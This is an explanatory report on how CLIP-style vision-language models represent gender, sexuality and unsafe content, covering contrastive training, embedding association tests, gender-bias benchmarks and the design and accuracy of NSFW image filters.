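# How vision-language models represent gender, sexuality and unsafe content

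## How models such as CLIP place images and words in one space

A contrastive vision-language model consists of two neural networks, one that turns images into lists of numbers and one that turns text into lists of the same length. Training gives a photograph and a fitting caption similar lists, so a computer can compare any picture with any sentence using simple arithmetic. Image search, content filters, image generators and chatbots that accept pictures all use such models. The best-known example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021.

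Models such as CLIP learn words like "woman", "gay" and "pornographic" only from hundreds of millions of captions on the web, without being given definitions, so they also pick up the habits of the people who wrote the captions. Where people describe pictures of women in sexual terms more often than they do pictures of men, training rewards a model for learning that association.

### The training objective

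Each of the two networks is an encoder, and the vector it assigns to an image or text is called an embedding. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and trained both encoders on 400 million pairs of images and captions. They searched public web sources for captions that contained any of 500,000 queries and took at most 20,000 pairs per query. The text encoder is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. For the image encoder, they tried both older convolutional networks and the vision transformer, which cuts a picture into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. A final matrix in each encoder makes the image and text embeddings the same length.

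The measure of fit between an image $I$ and a text $T$ is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings $f(I)$ and $g(T)$:

$$\mathrm{sim}(I,T)=\frac{f(I)\cdot g(T)}{\lVert f(I)\rVert\,\lVert g(T)\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match, regardless of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

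OpenAI's first plan was to train a network that would write out each caption. It proved slow. A network that only had to choose the right caption from a set learned far more efficiently, and this easier task became the contrastive objective. Take a batch of $N$ pairs. There are $N^2$ ways to put an image next to a caption, of which $N$ are real. Training raises the cosine similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of the $N^2-N$ false ones. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write the quantity to minimise as

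$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the embeddings of the $i$-th image and caption, scaled to length one so that their dot product is the cosine similarity. The left-hand fraction is the probability the model gives the correct caption for image $i$ among all captions in the batch, and the right-hand fraction is the probability it gives the correct image for caption $i$. The number $t$, which the model also learns, sets how strongly a small difference in similarity affects these probabilities.

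An invented batch of three pairs shows the arithmetic. Suppose the similarities are these, and $t$ is 10:

| | "our dog on the sofa" | "the wedding of two friends" | "dancing at the office party" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the dog | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Photo of the wedding | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Photo of the party | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

For the dog photo, the right caption gets $e^{3}/(e^{3}+e^{1}+e^{0})$, or 84 per cent. The right caption gets only 67 per cent for the wedding photo, because the party caption fits it nearly as well, and 71 per cent for the party photo. The average negative logarithm of these probabilities is 0.31 (guessing would give 1.10). The table is symmetric, so the captions contribute the same amount to the loss as the images. The easiest way to lower the loss is to move weddings and parties apart. If their similarity fell from 0.2 to 0, the loss would drop to about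 0.14. CLIP's training used the same calculation on 32,768 pairs at a time.

The objective rewards encoding any regularity that helps to pick the right caption out of the batch, whether it is the shape of a dog's ears or a stereotype. It also treats every caption from another pair as wrong, even if it would describe the image well, an assumption that Zhai and colleagues call "usually noisy and imperfect". For example, if a batch contains photographs of two weddings, training pushes each photograph away from the other's caption.

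Zhai and colleagues proposed a variant, SigLIP, that drops the competition within the batch. It asks of each of the $N^2$ combinations separately whether image and text belong together:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_{ij}(t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)}}$$

where $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a real pair and −1 for a false one, and $b$ is a learned offset that starts at −10, because nearly all combinations are false. This loss needs less memory and did better in small batches; in large ones the difference nearly vanished. The geometry of the result is much the same.

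### Classification with written labels

A model that can match images with captions can also classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. To decide whether a photo shows a cat or a dog, the model embeds the sentences "A photo of a cat." and "A photo of a dog." and picks the one whose embedding has the higher cosine similarity to the photo's. On ImageNet, a benchmark of 1,000 kinds of object, CLIP's zero-shot accuracy was 76.2 per cent, the same as that of an earlier standard network trained on 1.28 million labelled examples.

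The wording of a label affects how well CLIP classifies images. Radford and colleagues note that "boxer" is a breed of dog in one dataset, but a text encoder without context could as easily represent it as an athlete. Replacing the bare label with the sentence "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 differently worded sentences raised it by another 3.5. Anyone can therefore build a classifier by typing a label, and its quality depends on the associations of the words used.

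A filter built on this method can turn the similarities into probabilities over a list of labels. These add up to one whatever the list contains, so a picture of a bicycle will be classified as a cat or a dog if those are the only labels. A filter can instead apply a cut-off to the image's similarity with a single phrase, but the cut-off has to be found by experiment, because image and text embeddings occupy somewhat separate regions of the space and even good matches usually score far below 1. According to *BiCLIP* (2026), SigLIP shares this "modality gap" with CLIP.

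### Where these models are at work

Image search is the most direct use of this shared space. A search engine embeds its whole collection once, embeds each query as it arrives, and returns the images nearest to it. The benchmark *MultiHaystack* (2026) evaluates CLIP and its successor SigLIP 2, among other models, on search in a mixed collection of more than 40,000 images, videos and documents. Newer search models relax the strict division into separate image and text encoders. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model that processes text, images, audio and video in one shared transformer and can embed a picture and a sentence together. Its training still includes a contrastive loss.

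Dataset builders use the same similarity score to decide which image-text pairs to keep. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) notes that LAION-2B, a public dataset of two billion pairs, was filtered with OpenAI's CLIP. Other groups then trained OpenCLIP, a family of open replications of CLIP, on LAION-2B. The original CLIP's scores therefore influenced OpenCLIP's training data and, through it, the scores that OpenCLIP gives.

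Image generators use a text encoder to turn the user's prompt into vectors that guide image generation. Early versions of Stable Diffusion used CLIP's text encoder. Anything the encoder associates with a word can therefore appear in the image.

Chatbots use CLIP's image encoder. *Counting Circuits* (2026) explains that in the open chatbot LLaVA-1.5, this encoder converts a picture into a sequence of embeddings, which the language model processes alongside the words of the conversation. Search uses only one embedding per picture, so a finding about that single embedding does not necessarily apply to a chatbot.

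CLIP is now old, and SigLIP 2 has taken over much of its role. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) kept the yes-or-no loss of SigLIP and added tasks such as writing captions and filling in hidden patches. The training data came from 10 billion images with captions in 109 languages. The team at Google DeepMind filtered it to reduce biases in how often sensitive groups appear and in what appears with them. With image encoders of about 300 million parameters, SigLIP 2 reaches 82.5 per cent on zero-shot ImageNet, compared with 75.5 for CLIP. Given a caption from COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, SigLIP 2 ranks the right photo first 54.7 per cent of the time, compared with 36.5 for CLIP.

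Alibaba's Qwen team started with the published SigLIP 2 weights and trained them further to make its chatbot's vision encoder, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) treats a SigLIP 2 encoder of roughly 400 million parameters as representative of recent practice. In *When Does Sharing Work?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended a single SigLIP 2 network to video and sound.

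Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison, in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They attached 70 image encoders to each of three small language models and tested the 210 systems on eleven benchmarks. Systems using SigLIP 2 or the MetaCLIP family, Meta's line of CLIP-style models, took most of the top places. The best system averaged 54.97 points, and the best one using OpenAI's original CLIP, from 2021, came 25th with 49.76.

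Chatbots may not keep relying on ready-made vision encoders such as CLIP's. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) confirm that most multimodal models still start from one, but they found that an encoder trained from scratch together with the language model did as well with the same total compute. The developers of the chatbot Kimi K3 already train its encoder this way. Google went further in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, replacing a vision encoder of 550 million parameters with a single matrix of 35 million (*Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026). This trend affects search and zero-shot filtering less, because they need images and sentences in one space.

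### Looking inside the image encoder

The structure of a vision transformer makes it possible to ask which part of the network puts a given piece of information into the embedding. Besides the patches, the network processes one extra vector, the class token, from which CLIP's final embedding comes. Each layer contains a set of attention heads, parallel units that move information between positions in the image, and then a small network (an MLP) that works on each position separately. Both *add* their output to the running vector and overwrite nothing. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this to write the embedding as a sum:

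$$f(I)\approx P z_0+\sum_{l}\sum_{h}P\,a_{l,h}+\sum_{l}P\,m_l$$

Here $z_0$ is the class token at the start, $a_{l,h}$ is what head $h$ in layer $l$ adds to it, $m_l$ is what the MLP of layer $l$ adds, and $P$ is the final projection matrix. Every term is a vector in the same space as the text embeddings, so the match between a picture and the sentence "a photo of a nurse" can be split into contributions from each head and each MLP.

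The equation is approximate because it omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step that depends on the whole vector. It also counts only direct contributions. An early head may matter because a later head uses its output, but the sum includes that influence in the later head's term.

Researchers measure how much a component matters by ablating it, which means replacing its output with zero or with its average over many images and seeing how the model's behavior changes. Using the average disrupts the model less because it removes only what is specific to each image. When Gandelsman and colleagues ablated the direct contributions of all MLPs at once in three OpenCLIP models, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell by only one to three points. Averaging out the attention layers also had little effect until they reached the last four, when accuracy collapsed. This shows that most of the direct contribution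 to the embedding comes from a few dozen attention heads in those layers.

Some of those heads specialise in a recognisable way. Gandelsman and colleagues searched for the sentences that best describe the variation in each head's output. The sentences for one head were about colours, those for another were about numbers of people and objects, and those for a third were about places around the world. Removing the heads that respond to the background raised accuracy in the worst-affected group from 48 to 73 per cent on a test in which photographs of land birds and water birds have misleading backgrounds. *Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to gender and occupation. Both teams worked on OpenCLIP. SigLIP 2 pools its patches with an additional attention step, so the sum would need reworking for that model.

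A concept such as gender or nudity may thus turn up at several levels:

- **A direction in the final embedding.** Subtracting the embedding of "a photo of a man" from that of "a photo of a woman" gives a direction along which one can score every image. Association tests, which compare how close two groups lie to some concept, also work on the final embedding.
- **An attention head**, whose contribution one can read against text or ablate.
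- **A sparse feature.** A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few active features from a large learned set, each ideally standing for one concept. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained such networks on CLIP, SigLIP 2 and two other models.

### What a filter has to separate

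This report distinguishes four terms. A gender label is the gender an annotator perceived or a caption stated, which may differ from the person's own identity. Sexual orientation is about who a person is attracted to, and a photograph gives at most indirect signs of it, such as two men kissing at their wedding. Sexual content is nudity or sexual activity in an image or text, whoever is involved. Unsafe content is whatever a dataset or classifier labels harmful or "not safe for work" (NSFW), most often sexual content but sometimes also violence, hate or self-harm.

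Suppose a company wants to remove sexual images from a collection. It embeds a phrase such as "a pornographic photo", computes each image's similarity to it, and deletes every image above a cut-off. If the model places a woman in a swimsuit or the two men at their wedding nearly as close to that phrase as actual pornography, a cut-off strict enough to catch the pornography will delete them too. A looser cut-off would keep more of the harmless images but miss more of the pornography. The information needed to separate them may lie along another direction, in a particular head or in a sparse feature. Can an engineer find it and use it to tell the two kinds of image apart?

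## Gender in the embedding: information, association and unequal treatment

Someone who calls a vision-language model gender-biased may mean one of three things. One is that its embeddings contain *information* about gender, so a classifier can identify from an embedding whether the photograph shows a woman or a man. Another is *association*, where the embeddings of women's photographs lie closer to some concept, such as pleasantness, than those of men's. The third is *unequal treatment*, where a system built on the model makes different decisions about women and men, such as deleting more harmless pictures of women. A model can contain the information without the association, and the association without unequal treatment, so evidence for one claim does not establish another. For all three, most researchers test with only two gender labels, woman and man, which leaves out people who are neither.

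### Reading gender from an embedding

Information is the easiest of these to establish. In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings of FairFace, a set of face photographs labelled for gender, race and age. The classifier takes a weighted sum of the embedding's 512 numbers and compares it with a cut-off. It predicted the gender label correctly for 94.7 per cent of the photographs, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

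Researchers have tried to remove gender information from CLIP's embeddings since the model's first year. *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?* (2021) found a large gender bias in CLIP's image search and proposed dropping the coordinates that shared the most information with the gender labels. A later method, SFID, replaces the coordinates that best predict gender with neutral values. When Zhao and colleagues used SFID to replace 100 of the 512 coordinates, the classifier still recovered gender for 94.0 per cent of the photographs. The information is spread over far more than 100 coordinates, and some of these coordinates also help predict race and age. Of the 100 most useful coordinates for gender, 37 were also among the top 100 for race and 31 among the top 100 for age, where chance would give about 20.

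A classifier's success shows that gender information is available in the embedding, but not that CLIP relies on it in any particular task, because the researchers supplied the labels and fitted the classifier's weights. Many tasks also need this information. A search engine that could not tell women from men would fail on the query "a woman repairing a bicycle". In *SANER* (2024), a modified CLIP text encoder made Stable Diffusion produce a more equal mix of women and men, and the generator still drew the right gender every time a prompt stated one. Removing gender by projection, a cruder method, made the generator draw men even for "A photo of a female doctor".

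### The embedding association test

The standard measure of association is the embedding association test, which Aylin Caliskan and two colleagues devised in 2017 for word embeddings. It needs four sets of embeddings. Two of them, $X$ and $Y$, represent the groups, for instance photographs of women and of men. The other two, $A$ and $B$, represent opposite attributes, for instance pleasant and unpleasant words. The test also works with occupations or sexual content as attributes. Each item $w$ from either group gets a score, its mean cosine similarity to $A$ minus its mean cosine similarity to $B$:

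$$s(w)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size $d$ is the difference between the two groups' mean scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores of all items together:

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}\,s(x)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}\,s(y)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w)}$$

Take four invented photographs:

| | Mean cosine with pleasant words | Mean cosine with unpleasant words | $s$ |
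|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Woman 2 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Man 1 | 0.20 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Man 2 | 0.19 | 0.22 | −0.03 |

The women's mean score is 0.03 and the men's is −0.02, a gap of 0.05. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.031, so $d$ is about 1.6. This uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of items; dividing by the number of items gives about 1.9. A permutation test usually accompanies the effect size. It reassigns the items to the two groups in every possible way and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. Four photographs split into two pairs in only six ways, so even this perfect separation has a one in six probability of arising by chance, and real tests need many more items.

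A little algebra shows how an embedding can contain information about gender without the association. If all embeddings have length one, the gap between the groups' mean scores equals

$$(\bar{x}-\bar{y})\cdot(\bar{a}-\bar{b})$$

where the bars stand for the average embedding of each set. The left-hand difference points from men to women, and the right-hand one from unpleasant to pleasant. If the two are at right angles, the gap is zero, however easily a classifier can tell the groups apart. An association exists when the direction that separates women from men also leads some way towards the concept.

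### What a large effect size shows

In the example, a $d$ of 1.6 reflects that both women score higher than both men, but it does not measure how far apart they are in absolute terms. Dividing all four scores by ten leaves $d$ unchanged, although the gap shrinks to 0.005. Subtracting 0.1 from every score also leaves $d$ unchanged, although all four photographs are then closer to the unpleasant words. The effect size measures the difference between the groups relative to the spread of the scores, so a tiny but consistent difference can make it large.

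The test fails when there are very few items. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proved that with one word in each group, $d$ is always 2 or −2, the most extreme values possible when the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by the number of items. When they compared "door" with "curtain", "door" was the more male word with an effect size of 2 if the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but the more female word with the same effect size if the attributes were "woman" and "man". Their experiments used older word embeddings, but the arithmetic is the same for CLIP.

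A small $d$ does not prove fairness either. Suppose two women's photographs score 0.04 and −0.04, and two men's photographs also score 0.04 and −0.04. Every photograph leans one way or the other, but the group means are equal, so $d$ is zero. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) treats this case formally. *The SAME score* (2022) concludes that a high effect size is a sure sign of bias and a low one means little. The first claim seems too strong, given the door and curtain examples. A high effect size is good evidence of an association if the sets are large and the researchers fixed them in advance.

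### Where the associations come from

In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) applied the test to 131 CLIP models that differed in size, architecture and training data (26 datasets in all). For attributes, they used the 25 most pleasant and 25 most unpleasant items from collections that people had rated. These items were either images or words placed in neutral sentences such as "This is the word happy". Running 26 tests on each model gave 3,406 effect sizes.

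Flowers were more closely associated with pleasantness than insects were (average $d$ of 1.34), as were musical instruments compared with weapons (1.49). For gender, the average was 0.36 in the direction of women being more pleasant, but the standard deviation was 0.46, so results varied widely across models and tests. The direction matches earlier findings about human language. "Biased against women" is a poor summary of a positive $d$, since a positive value can mean that women are closer to pleasant words such as "joyful", and the same model can still place them closer to a demeaning concept.

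Ghate and colleagues used a regression to test whether training dataset, architecture, number of parameters and dataset size explained the differences between models. Only the training dataset had a clear effect. The baseline was CC12M, a dataset whose makers had replaced people's names with a placeholder. Associations were stronger than the baseline in models trained on LAION data (a coefficient of 0.33), OpenAI's original data (0.35) and the DFN datasets (0.61), for which a neural network had selected pairs that make models more accurate. The study compared existing models, so other differences between the datasets' users may play a part. Still, the absence of any clear effect of architecture or size across 131 models is informative.

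The same study correlated effect sizes with accuracy on 35 image classification and retrieval tasks. For flowers, insects, instruments and weapons, more accurate models had stronger associations, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.82. For gender, the correlations were negative, at −0.51 when the test compared photographs of people with pleasant and unpleasant words and −0.27 when it used only text. More accurate models thus tended to associate women less strongly with pleasantness, relative to men. These correlations do not show a link between association and unequal treatment, because accuracy on a general benchmark does not measure whether a model serves women and men equally well.

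In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender of nearly 200 million people in LAION-400M, a public training set of 400 million image-text pairs. For each of 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they computed what share of the single-gender images with that word in the caption showed women. They then measured how much closer the word lay to photographs of women than to photographs of men in CLIP models trained on LAION-400M.

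The two quantities correlated at between 0.75 and 0.84, depending on which photographs represented women and men. A straight line through the data explained 57 to 71 per cent of the variation between categories, and the pattern held across 12 CLIP models. So if captions containing "sailor" mostly accompany pictures of men, CLIP will probably place "sailor" nearer to photographs of men. These percentages describe variation between categories, so they do not mean that the data caused 60 or 70 per cent of the bias and the algorithm the rest. Some of the unexplained variation may also come from the data indirectly, for example when a word picks up an association from other words that often appear with it.

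The annotations also suggest a reason for the link between women and pleasantness. Among captions with a clear positive or negative tone, 21 per cent were negative for images of women, compared with 33 per cent for images of men. Men also appeared with crime-related words 57 per cent more often than their share of the dataset would predict.

### From association to unequal treatment

Whether an association leads to unequal treatment depends on the rule used to make decisions. If a filter deletes every photograph whose score $s$ exceeds a cut-off, then a cut-off of 0.1 keeps all four photographs in the table. A cut-off of 0.03 deletes one photograph of a woman, and a cut-off of 0 deletes both photographs of women and neither photograph of a man. The embeddings and the effect size are the same in all three cases.

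When a system makes its decisions directly from cosine similarities, the association carries over into those decisions. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, studied two CLIP models and BLIP-2, an image-text model from Salesforce. In one of eight experiments, they took a thousand face images for each of six groups, such as Black women and white men, and computed how much closer each face lay to 25 pleasant sentences than to 25 unpleasant ones. They then used each face to retrieve the 500 best-matching sentences from a pool built on 20,000 words, and averaged the pleasantness of those words. Across 114 analyses of this kind, the rank correlation between the association and the search result averaged 0.83.

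A high correlation was to be expected, because both measurements use cosine similarities from the same embeddings, but its strength varied by group. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* reports a correlation of 0.86 for white women but only 0.51 for Asian men when group labels served as queries for images in BLIP-2. Each correlation is calculated across the items within one group, so it shows that a face with a less pleasant association retrieves less pleasant words. It does not show that one group as a whole fares worse than another.

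The link between bias in CLIP and bias in a finished system becomes much harder to find once developers add further trained layers. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) connected ten CLIP models of similar accuracy but different levels of bias to the same small language model, Phi-3. They left CLIP and the language model unchanged and trained only a small network between them, as in LLaVA. They compared bias in each CLIP model with bias in the finished system's captions and answers to questions. None of the 28 correlations, which covered several measures and attributes such as gender and skin tone, was statistically significant. The strongest was 0.61, between ethnicity bias in CLIP and skin-tone bias in the finished system.

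Ten models are few for such a test: a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.65 to count as significant, so the test could have missed a moderate link. Ramos and colleagues' explanation is a better argument. All ten systems had to fit the same language model, and training made them more alike. The average similarity between the models' representations of a set of images rose from 0.940 to 0.994, which left little room for the original differences to show. In research on text, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) similarly reports that a model can have a social association that does not determine its answer when legitimate evidence is stronger, and that a better score on an association test can leave behaviour unchanged. An association test is therefore a useful warning for a search engine or filter that ranks images by cosine similarity, but judging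 a chatbot requires testing its own answers.

### Objects and backgrounds in gender-bias benchmarks

Photographs of women and men also differ in their objects and backgrounds, which complicates tests of unequal treatment. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (September 2025), Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues examined four common collections of photographs with gender labels: COCO-gender, FACET, MIAP and PHASE. A classifier they trained to guess the label from only a list of the objects in the picture was right 71 to 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. A classifier given the picture with the person blacked out was right 58 to 66 per cent of the time.

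For CLIP-style models, the usual benchmark score is MaxSkew. Researchers search a gender-balanced collection with a neutral phrase such as "a photo of a doctor" and look at the top $k$ results. If $\phi_g(k)$ is the share of those results with gender label $g$, the score is

$$\mathrm{MaxSkew@}k=\max_{g}\,\log\frac{\phi_g(k)}{1/2}$$

It is 0 for an even split. If 700 of the top 1,000 photographs show men, it is $\log(0.7/0.5)$, or about 0.34.

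Hirota and colleagues then altered the photographs without changing the gender cues and measured how much the score changed. Masking a tenth of the objects changed one standard CLIP model's score by 17 per cent on average. Blurring the background slightly changed it by up to 43 per cent, and blurring it strongly by up to 51 per cent. For a result with 70 per cent men, a 25 per cent change in the score would mean roughly 64 or 76 per cent men instead. Changes in lighting, which differs little between photographs of women and men, usually changed the score by less than 2 per cent. A SigLIP model was less sensitive to masked objects than the CLIP models, but blurring the background still changed its score by 9 to 28 per cent.

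Bias scores varied more for generative models, which answer questions about a picture in words. Each score was the difference in how often the model answered "yes" for women and for men to questions such as "Is this person selfish?" A slight blur changed the score by as much as 175 per cent. On FACET, the chatbot Qwen2-VL went from the least biased of the models to the second most biased when the researchers masked objects. Some of this variation arises because a small change can double a small score, so Hirota and colleagues left out scores very close to zero. They recommend publishing each bias score together with its sensitivity to such alterations.

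Their criticism applies most strongly to claims about causes. Suppose a search for doctors returns mostly men because the men in the collection are standing in front of hospital equipment. The treatment is still unequal, since women appear less often in the results. But an engineer who concludes that the model links men to medicine, and removes a gender direction from the embedding, may have fixed the wrong thing. The choice of photographs also affects how models compare. Ramos and colleagues ranked 29 CLIP models by how unequally they matched captions to photographs of women and men, first on a whole collection and then on clusters within it. The ranking on photographs of sports had a correlation of −0.01 with the ranking on the whole collection.

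### Images of ambiguous gender

One way to separate gender from its surroundings is to use pictures in which nobody's gender is visible. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (May 2026), Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji tested four generative models this way: LLaVA, InternVL and two versions of Qwen's chatbot. They did not test standalone contrastive encoders such as CLIP. They generated more than 800 images of faceless or hidden figures at work in 15 occupations, and a human checker discarded any with visible signs of gender.

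Three of the models almost never mentioned gender when asked to describe what the person was doing. When asked to guess "male" or "female" in one word, they mostly answered "male", even for occupations in which nearly all American workers are women. They labelled hairdressers, 92 per cent of whom are women, male in 88 to 97 per cent of answers, and babysitters in 72 to 97 per cent. Make-up artists were the only occupation that all four models labelled mostly female. A forced guess is artificial, and a model that normally writes "the person" may do no harm in ordinary use.

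The researchers also measured gender associations inside the models. At each layer of the language model, they mapped the vectors for image patches into the text embedding space, found the 20 nearest words in a list of male and female terms, and calculated the balance between male and female words. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the balance leaned female in the middle layers, but this lean fell sharply towards the final layers, and the most common answer was "male". No occupation showed a male-leaning balance followed by mostly "female" answers.

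The word "suppress" in the title implies a mechanism, but the evidence for one is partial. Removing a gender direction from the middle layers made "female" answers rarer, so the models use at least some of this information. The researchers have not found what causes the late drop. Their scores also depend on a mapping between image and text vectors, and they did not directly test how it affects the results. One Qwen model showed a milder drop before instruction tuning, which suggests that safety training strengthened the pattern but did not create it. The drop happens in the language model's layers, and CLIP-based image search has no such layers, so the result gives no reason to expect the same male default there.

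Small details changed the gender association even when no face or body was visible. A pink hat on a construction worker cut the lean toward male by about half, and pink scrubs on a nurse more than doubled the lean toward female compared with blue scrubs.

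## What counts as unsafe content, and how the embedding separates it

Whether a safety filter treats women and men unequally depends partly on what its makers count as unsafe, and this definition varies between datasets and classifiers. A filter also needs a rule for deciding from an image's embedding whether to keep or delete the image.

### Definitions in use

The broadest definitions of unsafe content are lists of topics. Research on image generators often uses seven: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. These come from *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), which introduced I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts for testing whether generators produce inappropriate pictures. The researchers collected the prompts by searching an online gallery for 26 keywords. The categories are wide: sexual content includes both "sexual acts" and "nudity" as keywords,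 self-harm includes "eating disorder", and shocking images includes "bodily fluids".

*Safe-CLIP* (Poppi, Poppi and colleagues, 2023) uses the seven categories to report how well its modified CLIP ignores unsafe content, but builds its training data from 20 narrower concepts. To match the two lists, it puts nudity under sexual content, weapons under illegal activity, and blood under shocking images rather than violence. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) follows OpenAI's content policy for the image generator DALL·E, which adds deception, politics, health and spam to the seven. Three of the researchers labelled 12,932 images using these definitions. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was only 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

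NudeNet, an open-source detector that does not use CLIP, is much narrower. It draws a box around each body part it finds and assigns one of 18 labels, such as "exposed buttocks" or "covered female breast". None of these labels means "unsafe", so each user has to decide which ones count. *Safe Latent Diffusion* counted only exposed genitalia. A study that also counts exposed breasts will find more unsafe images with the same detector, so the two results are not comparable.

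LAION's detector gives each image a single score from 0 (safe) to 1 (NSFW). Its training labels define what counts as NSFW. *nsfw clip*, a training script in abhishek-kumar's copy of the detector's repository (*CLIP-based-NSFW-Detector*), labels "porn", "hentai" (pornographic drawings in a Japanese style) and "sexy" images as unsafe, and "neutral" and "drawings" as safe. The score does not cover violence; the violence detectors are in separate files in the same repository.

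The five names match those in a dataset by the data scientist Alexander Kim. Synced (2019) reported that Kim's "sexy" category covers nude photographs, bikinis and beach volleyball. In *NSFW Data Scraper*, Kim (as alex000kim) calls the categories "loosely defined" and the data noisy. The match suggests, but does not prove, that LAION used this dataset or one like it.

### From an embedding to a decision

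Stable Diffusion's safety checker compares each finished picture with fixed concepts. It embeds the picture with CLIP and computes the cosine similarity to stored vectors for concepts such as "nude", "sex" and "porn". *DiffGuard* (2024) counts 17 of these vectors, *UnsafeBench* 20. Each concept $c_k$ has its own threshold $\tau_k$, and the checker blocks the picture if

$$\cos(f(I),c_k)>\tau_k\quad\text{for at least one } k$$

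Suppose there are two concepts, with thresholds of 0.20 and 0.24. A picture with similarities of 0.19 and 0.23 passes, although it is close to both thresholds. A picture with similarities of 0.21 and 0.05 comes out black, because exceeding one threshold is enough. Adding a concept to the list can therefore only increase the number of blocked pictures.

The developers set the thresholds by hand and keep the concepts hidden to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer, according to *sd nsfw*, a copy of the model's documentation. This secrecy also makes mistakes hard to explain. In a blog post, Boykis (2022) describes asking for a picture of dolphins and getting a black image.

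The alternative is to train a classifier on the embeddings of labelled images. In its simplest form, it computes

$$p(I)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot f(I)+b)}}$$

where training chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ so that $p$ is near 1 for images labelled unsafe and near 0 for the rest. LAION's detector uses a small neural network in place of the weighted sum, so its boundary can curve. The network takes the 768 numbers of a CLIP embedding as input. NVIDIA's *NSFW Filter*, part of a toolkit for preparing training data, includes this detector and by default removes every image that scores above 0.5. NVIDIA advises users to look at a sample of scores before settling on a threshold. A score of 0.5 need not mean an even chance that an image is unsafe, since the scores also depend on how common unsafe images were in the training set.

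Comparing an image's embedding with a single concept is equivalent to applying a linear classifier. If the embeddings have length one, testing whether $\cos(f(I),c)$ exceeds $\tau$ is the same as testing whether $w\cdot f(I)+b$ exceeds zero, with $w=c$ and $b=-\tau$. These weights, with any associations they carry, come from CLIP's text encoder. A trained classifier instead learns its weights from labelled examples and will use any difference between the safe and unsafe images. If the unsafe images show mostly women and the safe ones do not, gender helps to predict the label, so the classifier will learn to use it.

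The classifier Q16 combines the two methods. It compares an image's CLIP embedding with two vectors, one for acceptable and one for unacceptable images, and training adjusts both vectors to fit the labels. The labels came from people in the United States who rated pictures from 1 (immoral) to 5 (moral), and an average below 2.5 counted as inappropriate. The pictures included almost no explicit nudity, so researchers often pair Q16 with NudeNet and call an image unsafe if either classifier flags it. Poppi and colleagues used this pairing to evaluate images generated with Safe-CLIP. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) applies a related idea to prompts. A small network reshapes CLIP's text embeddings, and the filter then compares each prompt with sets of harmless and harmful concepts.

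*UnsafeBench* compared several of these classifiers on sexual content. It used the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged images that are unsafe and the share of unsafe images that the classifier flags.

| Classifier | Method | F1, images from the web | F1, AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's checker | Fixed concepts and thresholds | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| LAION's detector | Small network on CLIP embeddings | 0.783 | 0.678 |
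| NudeNet | Network trained without CLIP | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| GPT-4V | Chatbot that answers questions about the image | 0.866 | 0.827 |

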